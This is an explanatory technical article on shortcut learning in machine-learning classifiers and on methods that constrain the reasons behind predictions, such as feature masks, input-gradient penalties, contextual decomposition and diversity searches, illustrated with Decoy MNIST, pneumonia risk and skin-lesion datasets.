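# Constraining the reasons behind predictions with annotations, invariances and explanation penalties

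## Why correct answers do not fix the reason for them

Annotations, invariances and explanation penalties are ways to specify what a machine-learning model's predictions should depend on, in addition to which predictions are correct. Researchers developed them because a model can give the right answer for a reason its designer would reject, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

Ordinary training here means supervised learning. A designer collects inputs, such as photographs or patient records, and attaches to each one a label, the correct answer. The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it (millions of them, in a typical neural network), and training changes those numbers until the outputs match the labels closely. Given examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), training looks for the function f that makes

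(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from its label. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Afterwards the designer checks the model on a test set, usually examples from the same source that played no part in training. The formula is silent on why f gives the output it gives, so two functions that agree on the examples get the same score.

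*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs where most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network can reach a low error by learning what the animals look like, or by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. If it relies on the landscape, it fails on a cow at the beach.

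The intended concept is the rule the designer wants the model to follow, including on inputs unlike those in training. A core feature is one that the intended concept depends on, such as the shape of the animal. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept, such as the colour of the ground.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image recogniser labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. Three pictures are weak evidence, but the paper also includes a larger experiment with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations got 19% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41% of pictures from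 nine locations that were not in its training data. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. Because a gap remained after cropping, the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation.

A test set from the same source would not have exposed the problem, because it contains the same pastures. An out-of-distribution test exposes it by using data whose correlations differ from those in training. Breaking the score down by group also exposes it. If a test set has 950 animals on their usual ground and 50 on the other kind, the landscape rule scores 95% overall but 0% on the 50. A model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst is called its worst-group accuracy, and that subgroup is often the one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

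### When the labels favour the wrong rule

In the cow example, the better rule fits the data as well as the shortcut does, but sometimes the better rule fits worse. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One system in the project learned explicit rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

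Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked so well. Every label was correct, but a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' death rate.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers inferred that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have repaired that, but they could not see what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, where anyone can find the weight on asthma and change its sign. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable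 kind of model on 9,847 patients from the project, the asthma pattern appeared again.

An untreated patient's risk does depend on asthma, so asthma isn't quite a shortcut in the sense above. The model had the direction of the effect wrong. Constraining it to ignore asthma would therefore only partly fix the error, because asthma must raise the predicted risk.

### Counting the rules

In a small case, we can calculate exactly how much a designer's statement adds to a set of labels. Suppose each input has three yes-or-no features: whether the animal has a hump, whether it has a long neck, and whether the ground is sandy. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 is a humped, long-necked animal on grass. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "camel" (1) or "not camel" (0) to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

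If the training data labels 000 and 010 as "not a camel" and 110 as "camel", three of the eight entries are fixed and five are free, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the data perfectly. ERM gives all 32 the same score, including the rule that every animal on sand is a camel. All three examples are on grass, so the labels provide no evidence about animals on sand.

If we also require that the third feature not matter, inputs that differ only in their last digit must get the same answer.

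| Input | With the three labels | With the statement as well |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | free | 0, to match 000 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | free | 0, to match 010 |
| 100 | free | free |
| 101 | free | must match 100 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | free | 1, to match 110 |
| Rules left | 32 | 2 |

The eight inputs have become four pairs. The labels determine the answer for three of the pairs but not the fourth, so two rules remain: "a camel is an animal with a hump" and "a camel is an animal with a hump and a long neck". They give different answers for the zebu, the humped cattle of South Asia. Choosing between them would take another label or another statement.

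If the designer had wrongly declared the first feature irrelevant, no rule would have fit the labels, because 010 and 110 differ only in that feature and have different labels. Even a correct declaration leaves many more rules as the number of features grows. Declaring one feature irrelevant reduces the number of possible rules to its square root, so with three features, 256 rules become 16 before any labels are considered. With twenty features, the number falls from 2 to the power 1,048,576 to 2 to the power 524,288.

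### Inductive bias and the easier feature

The three labels alone give a learner no basis for classifying the five unlabelled inputs, because for each one, 16 of the 32 surviving rules predict "camel" and 16 predict "not camel". The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in 1980 in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He argued that a learner can go beyond its examples only if it has some reason to prefer one rule to another besides agreement with those examples. This reason is called its inductive bias, and every learner that generalizes has one, even if nobody chose it.

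Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the bias in neural networks to the architecture, training data, loss and optimisation procedure together. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location or the number of white pixels could each have separated the classes. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

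Studies usually find that networks rely on whichever feature is easier to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. To find out which half a trained network relied on, they shuffled one half across the test images and left the other alone. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs barely changed it. In their artificial datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

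Later research distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input), as *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) explains. Shortcuts tend to be highly available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical analysis mainly of linear networks, finds that shortcuts dominate the output after training even though they predict the label less well than the core features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds the same pattern outside toy data, in networks that classify textures. These networks rely on a few coarse, low-frequency components of the image when the many fine ones would predict better.

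One might hope that more data cures this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give reasons to think it does only sometimes. They treat learning as compression. A rule p costs a fixed number of bits to describe, L(p), plus some excess bits for each label that it predicts imperfectly, so with N examples the learner prefers the rule with the smallest

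L(p) + N × (average excess bits per label).

If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the saving makes up for the extra length after 10,000 examples. Up to that point, more data helps. But the data may also contain a cue that is more complicated than the intended rule and predicts the training labels even better, and with enough examples that cue replaces the intended rule. Marty and colleagues built digit images with colour as the easy shortcut and watermarks, which revealed the batch an image came from, as the complicated cue. In the experiments with watermarks, networks' reliance on the shape of the digit rose and then fell as the amount of data grew. Across all their settings, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which networks switched. The images were semi-artificial,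 with cleanly separate features, and the researchers expect real tasks to be messier.

A learner may favour a shortcut because it is more reliable in training, as well as because it is easier to learn. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a case with one core feature and one shortcut, both binary and equally simple. Suppose the core feature matches the label 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut 90% of the time. ERM with a linear classifier then follows the shortcut, as it does whenever the shortcut is the more reliable of the two. If the shortcut matches the label only 35% of the time in the test data, the model is wrong on 65% of cases. But if the shortcut still holds 85% of the time, the same model is more accurate than the core feature. A good score on one out-of-distribution test is therefore weak evidence that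 a model uses the core feature, because the correlation may not have shifted far enough to reveal reliance on the shortcut.

### Underspecification

The same training procedure can produce different rules from run to run. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points,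 about twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images gave no useful indication of its score on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger model, first trained on 300 million images, did much better on both tests but still varied more on the distorted images than on the ordinary ones.

Their language experiment examines reasons directly, whereas pixelation tests sturdiness more than reasons. The researchers made 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, again varying only the random seed. All the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked professions to gender, for instance by checking whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these associations and the real share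 of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so how much a model relied on gender depended on chance.

Newer work finds the same pattern in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of one model ended within 0.04 percentage points of one another in word error rate on recordings like those in training. On Common Voice, which comes from a different source, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest. Six runs is a small sample, but the difference in scale is hard to attribute to noise. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, because changing the seed alone can change scores, it takes stronger evidence to show that one medical-imaging method beats another. The same caution applies to any claim that a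 constraint on reasons has helped.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well, from what they call structural failure, where the data favor the wrong rule. In the first case, a constraint only has to select one of those rules, possibly without lowering ordinary test accuracy. In a structural failure such as the asthma pattern, the constraint has to work against the data, and the corrected model will look slightly worse on any test set from the same hospitals. A designer who judges constraints by ordinary test accuracy will therefore reject the ones that matter most.

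### What a designer can add, and how to check it

Designers can supply what the labels leave out in several ways. A feature mask marks the parts of an input that should not affect the prediction, so that training can penalise the model for responding to them. A rationale is the part of an input, or a written reason, that a person gives to justify the label. An environment is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions, and a learner that knows which batch each example came from can look for relations that hold in every batch. Designers can also add altered copies of examples. Data augmentation usually keeps the label, while a counterfactual edit is a minimal change that makes a different label correct.

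The goal behind all of these is a model that is "right for the right reasons". *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applies the phrase to models whose learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Nobody can read such rules off a large network with confidence, so we have to test its behaviour instead. The prediction should stay the same when only irrelevant features change, and it should change when core features do. D'Amour and colleagues call comparisons of this sort contrastive evaluations, because they compare an input with modified versions of itself. The animal classifier should still answer "cow" when the cow is pasted onto sand, but its answer should change when a camel replaces the cow in the pasture. For the pneumonia model, adding asthma to a patient's record should raise the predicted risk.

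Both halves of the test are necessary. A model that answers "cow" to every picture passes the first half perfectly, and a model that changes its answer whenever the picture changes will do well on the second. Even a model that passes both has been tested only on the changes that somebody thought to make.

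## Decoy MNIST: penalising reliance on pixels marked irrelevant

The simplest information a designer can add to a set of labels is which parts of the input should not matter. In 2017, Ross and colleagues encoded this information as feature masks and added a penalty to the loss for the model's sensitivity to the masked parts. One of their tests, Decoy MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicates the digit.

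### The input gradient

Penalising sensitivity during training requires a cheap way to measure it for every example. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient. If a model's output for the input x = (x₁, …, x_D) is f(x), its input gradient is the list of derivatives

∇ₓf(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_D),

with one entry per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Ordinary training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights while the input stays fixed.

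Penalties on input gradients go back to Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. They reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output, so they added a term to the usual loss that grows with the gradient. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes their loss for one example as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖²,

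where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing derivatives by working backwards through a network's layers. The method is "double" because training needs derivatives of something that is already a derivative. Drucker and Le Cun found that it improved accuracy on test data and made the weights smaller. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), they had to work out the derivatives by hand, a job that modern software does automatically.

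Double backpropagation applies its gradient penalty to all features, which favours smooth functions in general. Ross and colleagues applied the penalty only to features that a designer had marked as irrelevant, so that it ruled out particular reasons for a prediction.

### The loss

The designer's marks form a matrix A, with a row for each training example and a column for each feature. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant to the label of example i, and 0 otherwise. Let ŷᵢₖ be the probability that the network gives to class k for example i, let yᵢₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let θ stand for the weights. Training then minimises

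L = − Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ
  + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ × ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ)²
  + λ₂ Σₘ θₘ².

Ross and colleagues label the first line "right answers". It is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the correct classes get high probabilities. The second line, "right reasons", sums the squared gradients with respect to the marked features. The third is a common penalty on large weights.

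If A contains only zeros, the second line disappears. If it contains only ones, the loss is close to double backpropagation, but Ross (2018) notes in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that double backpropagation uses the log-probability of the correct class instead of the sum over all classes.

Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on the relevant features because those gradients should often be small. A clearly written 7 is still a 7 when one pixel of its stroke fades, so a good model's output should barely change. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be at each relevant pixel of each image, whereas the target for an irrelevant pixel is zero.

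They also considered removing the marked features altogether, but annotations can be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the network use a marked feature if it helps enough in predicting the labels. Another option was to vary the irrelevant parts at random during training, but then someone has to decide which variations make sense for each kind of data. Because A has a separate row for each example, the marked region can also differ between images, which is necessary when the grey square can appear in any corner.

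### The penalty in a two-class model

A logistic model with two classes is simple enough to work through. It gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a weighted sum of the features, and gives the second class 1 − p. For a feature with weight w, the derivative of log p is (1 − p)w and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw. The sum over classes is therefore

(1 − p)w − pw = (1 − 2p)w.

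Suppose the masked feature has weight 2. For an example with p = 0.9, the summed gradient is (1 − 1.8) × 2 = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. When p = 0.5, the square is zero for any weight.

The masked feature has its greatest effect on p at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. The table compares the feature's effect on p with the penalty, and with the penalty that would result from using only the correct class, as in double backpropagation. In each row, the first class is correct and w = 2.

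| p | Rate of change of p, p(1 − p)w | Penalty with the sum over classes | Penalty with the correct class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.84 | 0.0004 |

The penalty in the last column shrinks as the model becomes confident, and a model with a good shortcut soon becomes confident about nearly all its training examples. The sum over classes stays large for those examples but is almost zero for examples near the decision boundary, where a slight change in the masked feature could flip the answer. Ross and colleagues also tried the log-probability of the predicted class alone, and found the two versions comparable and the sum slightly more stable.

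In a logistic model, the gap at the boundary does little harm because all examples share the same weight. The penalty on confident examples pushes that weight towards zero, which also shrinks its effect at the boundary. A neural network can have a different gradient at every point, so it could be insensitive to the masked feature on examples it classifies confidently but sensitive to it on doubtful ones, and this would barely raise the penalty.

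With ten classes, the summed gradient is Σₖ (1 − 10ŷₖ)∇zₖ, where zₖ is the network's score for class k before conversion to probabilities. Suppose 3 and 7 are tied at 0.5 each, and brightening a masked pixel raises the score for 3 exactly as fast as it lowers the score for 7. The two contributions cancel, so the penalty is again zero even though the pixel determines which digit the network predicts.

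A model can also reduce the penalty while still using the feature, by making less confident predictions. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while w stays at 2, the squared term drops from 2.56 to 0.64. Cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.36, but with a large enough λ₁ the drop in the penalty outweighs this increase. And because the gradient describes only the effect of slight changes around the training examples, it can be small even when the model relies heavily on the feature.

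### Digits with a grey square

MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, which got 96% of the ordinary test images right.

Each image in Decoy MNIST has a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the brightness of the square was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 had a white square (255), a 3 a light grey one (180) and a 7 a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shade was random. The same network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. In one error, it mistook a 7 for a 3, and the input gradient was large in the corner with the square.

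The researchers then marked the squares as irrelevant and trained again with the penalty. Test accuracy returned to the level of the same network on ordinary MNIST. Because the shades in the test were random, a network could only do that well by reading the digits. This is evidence that the network ignored the squares and still followed the digits, which are the two halves of the test for right reasons.

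The conditions were about as favourable to the penalty as they could be. The researchers had planted the shortcut, so they could mark its exact pixels, and it never overlapped with anything useful. The digits were also easy to learn without the squares. More recent results are weaker. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that penalties on explanations raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average when a shortcut stopped working, although the explanations looked considerably better.

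### Flowers attached to tumours

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues took 100 rows of measurements from a breast cancer dataset, 50 from each of its two classes. They added four measurements of a flower from the Iris dataset to each row, using one type of iris for each class. A classifier could use either the 30 cancer features or the four flower features.

Across 350 random training/test splits, the network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows with all 34 features. When the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows, the average fell to 81%. After they marked the four flower features as irrelevant and retrained, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. The dataset is tiny, but averaging over so many splits makes it unlikely that the drop came from an unlucky one.

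This experiment also supports using gradients to measure reliance. LIME, a popular alternative, explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. On the combined dataset, LIME identified only one important feature, a cancer measurement, even though the fall in accuracy had shown that the network depended on the flower measurements. The input gradients did reveal that dependence.

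LIME would also have been too slow, because penalising explanations requires computing them throughout training. Explaining one prediction on Decoy MNIST took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with the gradient. Ross and colleagues offer these timings only as a rough indication, but they differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

### How many examples need a mask?

Drawing masks takes work, so the method is much more useful if a few are enough. Ross and colleagues studied whether they are, using artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours, while in the other class neither was true. Either rule classified every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule each time they trained it from a new random start.

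Masking the corners made the model switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights) included some of them. A likely reason is that with 50 annotated images placed at random among about 20,000, roughly half the batches of 256 would contain none, so the updates from those batches would carry no penalty.

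The switch was gradual, with the network using a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks. A designer who supplies too few masks may therefore reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it.

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. When the researchers masked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy on small training sets. The researchers suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because three pixels can take different colours in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, while the corners can match in only four. A network that has to rely on the top-row rule may therefore need more labels.

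The figure of 50 examples comes from images with 25 pixels and two clean rules, so it is not a reliable guide to other datasets. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) still used the gradient penalty as a baseline on Decoy MNIST, and found that its worst-group accuracy fell quickly as fewer training examples had masks.

### Setting the strength

Designers usually choose a quantity like λ₁ by training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. If the squares in the validation images also reveal the label, a network that relies on the squares scores higher than one that relies on the digits, so this procedure selects a λ₁ near zero, which is too small.

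Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy when setting λ₁ and raising it until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equally large. If the penalty is much smaller, the labels dominate training and the network keeps using the shortcut. If it is much larger, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network guesses at random, which is an extreme case of the loss of confidence in the logistic example. λ₁ doesn't need to be precise, since being off by a factor of ten did not significantly affect accuracy.

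For most of their experiments this gave λ₁ = 1,000, but the number means little by itself because it depends on the units of the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the same function has gradients 255 times smaller and squared gradients about 65,000 times smaller. Choosing λ₁ by comparing the two terms of the loss adjusts for the units automatically.

Some evidence supports the recommendation, since test accuracy was also highest in the balanced region. But the researchers could see this only because the shortcut did not work on their test data. A designer without such data cannot check the rule of thumb this way.

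### Looking for other reasons without masks

Sometimes nobody knows which features are irrelevant. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds the masks from the models themselves. It works as follows:

1. Train a network without masks.
2. For each training example, mark the features with the largest input gradients. The researchers often marked those at least 0.67 times as large as the largest, which was typically 2–5% of them.
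3. Train a new network with these marks as the mask.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected, because the data contained only two good rules. On the combined flower and cancer data, the first network relied heavily on the flowers, while later ones were less accurate in training but more accurate on tests without the flowers. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the ordinary test accuracy, but by the last repetition the networks had in some cases begun to use the grey squares again.

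The procedure produces a list of models but does not identify the right one. In these experiments, the researchers could recognise the good models because they had test data without the shortcut, but a designer with such data would already know a good deal about the problem. The order of the list doesn't help either, because the procedure only moves away from whatever the previous models used. If the first network had relied on the digits, the same steps would have pushed the second towards the squares.

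Ross and colleagues therefore leave the choice to an expert who inspects the explanations. The choice can be difficult even when the features are readable. They also ran the procedure on messages from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The words with the largest gradients changed from one model to the next but mostly remained plausible, and test accuracy was unstable. An expert looking only for plausible words would have had little basis for choosing among the models.

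Somebody still has to choose a model, because all the models on the list fit the labels. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, point out that searching for several models only postpones the need for extra information until after training. They suggest using a small set of examples with different correlations, or having an expert inspect the models. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that learns several possible meanings of the labels, then picks one using a few labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. Choosing from a short list takes less annotation than masking a training set, provided that the right model is on the list.

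### When the right model never appears

An expert can only pick from the models that the search has found. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, call the search the most critical stage for this reason. They studied related methods that look for models that disagree on unlabelled data, rather than models with different gradients, and found that training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. Finding more models therefore does not guarantee that the expert will have a better one to pick.

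Find-another-explanation can fail at the first step. The 2017 paper states that once accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, "we have spanned the space of possible models". In the thesis, Ross weakened this to "may have spanned" and gave a counterexample in which each point has two coordinates, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either coordinate alone is enough to tell the classes apart, so there are two simple rules to find. But a network trained on these points tends to learn a diagonal boundary, which uses both coordinates about equally. Both gradients are then large everywhere, so the mask covers everything after one round and the search ends before finding either rule.

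The remedy is to train the models together. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, add up the ordinary losses of all the models and then add a penalty for each pair a and b,

λ cos²(∇ₓfₐ, ∇ₓf_b),

which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles and largest when they point along the same line. In the example with two coordinates, a straight boundary through the origin can separate the classes only if neither entry of its gradient is negative. Two such gradients are at right angles only if one lies along the first axis and the other along the second, so two accurate models with no penalty must each use a different coordinate. The researchers recovered these two rules in practice. They also recovered four rules from data with eight features, where ordinary networks, logistic regression and decision trees had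 all learned mixtures.

Teney and colleagues used a similar penalty on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph. Any one block was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks from different random starts, and all of them used only the handwritten digit. With the penalty, different networks in each set of 32 used different blocks, and together they covered all four. When only one block was informative, the best network for that block scored 96% on digits, 82% on house numbers, 69% on clothing and 61% on photographs, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of network could reach 69% on photographs when no other block was useful in training, so the penalised networks learned to use the hardest block, but not as well as they could have.

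Two models whose gradients are at right angles may still make their predictions for the same reasons. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez point out that if some pixels never vary in the training images, models can satisfy the penalty by having huge gradients on those pixels, without changing any of their predictions. Two models can also split an image by using alternate pixels, which puts their gradients at right angles at every training example even if both recognise the same grey square.

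## Skin lesions with coloured patches: when a small gradient hides large reliance

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a public collection of photographs used to train skin-cancer classifiers, contains a shortcut that nobody planted, unlike the one in Decoy MNIST. Almost half of its photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch, used for calibrating colours, next to the lesion, and none of its photographs of malignant lesions do. A classifier that answers "benign" whenever it detects a patch is always right about the archive's photographs with patches, but it would miss any cancer that a doctor photographed beside one.

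Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to remove this reliance through training. They used 21,654 photographs, 2,282 of which showed malignant lesions, and produced the masks automatically. A program divided each photograph into regions of similar colour, and a filter marked the regions whose colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone.

### Penalising the patch's whole contribution

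Their penalty uses contextual decomposition, which divides a network's output between a chosen group of features and everything else. For a group such as the pixels of a patch, it splits the network's score for a class into two parts,

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x),

where β(x) comes from the group and γ(x) is the rest. In the linear model g(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂, with only x₁ in the group, β(x) is 2x₁. If x₁ is 0.5, its contribution is 1, whereas its gradient is 2 whatever value x₁ has. In a deep network, the calculation carries both parts forward through every layer, with a fixed rule for dividing the output of each non-linear step.

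The designer chooses a target for each contribution, which is zero for the patches. The penalty is the absolute difference between contribution and target, summed over the marked groups and multiplied by a strength λ. Training needs no second derivatives. This saves memory, especially when researchers adjust only the last layers of an existing network, as Rieger and colleagues did.

The improvement was modest. The researchers measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most cancers and most of its cancer warnings are right. On test photographs without patches, F1 was 0.56 after ordinary training and 0.61 with the new penalty. But leaving the patched photographs out of the training set also raised F1, to 0.59, and requires no explanations. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered F1 to 0.46, although the comparison disadvantaged this method because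 it used so much memory that the researchers had to train in small batches and could not try many settings.

Penalties based on contextual decomposition can also target features that a mask cannot isolate. In another experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were inverted in the test images. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so masking the colour would mask the shape too. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, because a single pixel is enough to reveal colour but not shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, though the network still got most digits wrong. With the gradient penalty, accuracy stayed at 0.2%.

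The target doesn't have to be zero, either. On data about criminal defendants, an ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network changed these figures only to 44% and 23%. Requiring the network to give more weight to race and its interactions with other features lowered them to 39% and 20%. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, it would have been a mistake to tell the network that the feature was irrelevant.

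### The photographs that the archive lacks

The archive has no photographs of malignant lesions with patches, so an ordinary test set cannot be used to measure how a classifier performs on them. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) pasted patches from benign photographs into 361 malignant ones, leaving out any where the patch covered part of the lesion. The share of malignant lesions that the classifier detected (its sensitivity) fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

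They also used a second network to paint artificial skin over the patches in benign photographs. The share of these lesions that the classifier called benign fell from 0.999 to 0.788. It could still recognise most of them without a patch, but a patch was usually enough to outweigh the signs of cancer. A classifier may do well on photographs without patches, which is what Rieger and colleagues measured, and still miss cancers when a patch is present.

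Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that a designer who knows of a shortcut should simply remove it from the data. Nauta and colleagues had tried this by painting out all the patches in the training set and retraining. Patches still reduced the new classifier's sensitivity, from 0.839 to 0.512. Painting artificial skin over the same areas did not have this effect, so the patches themselves caused the drop, not the loss of what they covered. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the classifier responded unpredictably because it had never seen a patch in training. Removing a shortcut from the data therefore does not teach a model to ignore it, which matters if the shortcut will still appear when people use the model.

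### Flat at the training images, steep between them

A penalty on the input gradient does leave the patches in the training set. It can fail for a different reason, which one feature is enough to demonstrate. Let x be the strength of a patch's colour, where 0 is bare skin and 1 is a full patch, and suppose the model gives "benign" the probability

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5))).

| Strength of the patch, x | Probability of "benign", f(x) | Slope of f at x |
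|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |

The patch completely determines the answer. But a training photograph either has a patch or doesn't, so x is always 0 or 1, where the slope is about 0.0009. The squared slope is less than a millionth, so even at a strength of 1,000 the penalty is less than 0.001 per photograph.

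The original penalty of Ross and colleagues, which uses log-probabilities, would be large for this function, because the score behind the probability, 20(x − 0.5), has a slope of 20 everywhere. However, a network can also learn a curved score, such as 20f(x) − 10, which still runs from about −10 to about 10 but has a slope of only 0.018 at both ends.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced this failure in a small network with two input features, one of which should not matter. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between, so the irrelevant feature still affected the answer. A strong penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary, because small weights make the function smoother. Heo and colleagues also analysed a Gaussian process,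 a model that lets one specify exactly how smooth the learned function should be, and concluded that zero gradients at the training points guarantee little unless the function is very smooth.

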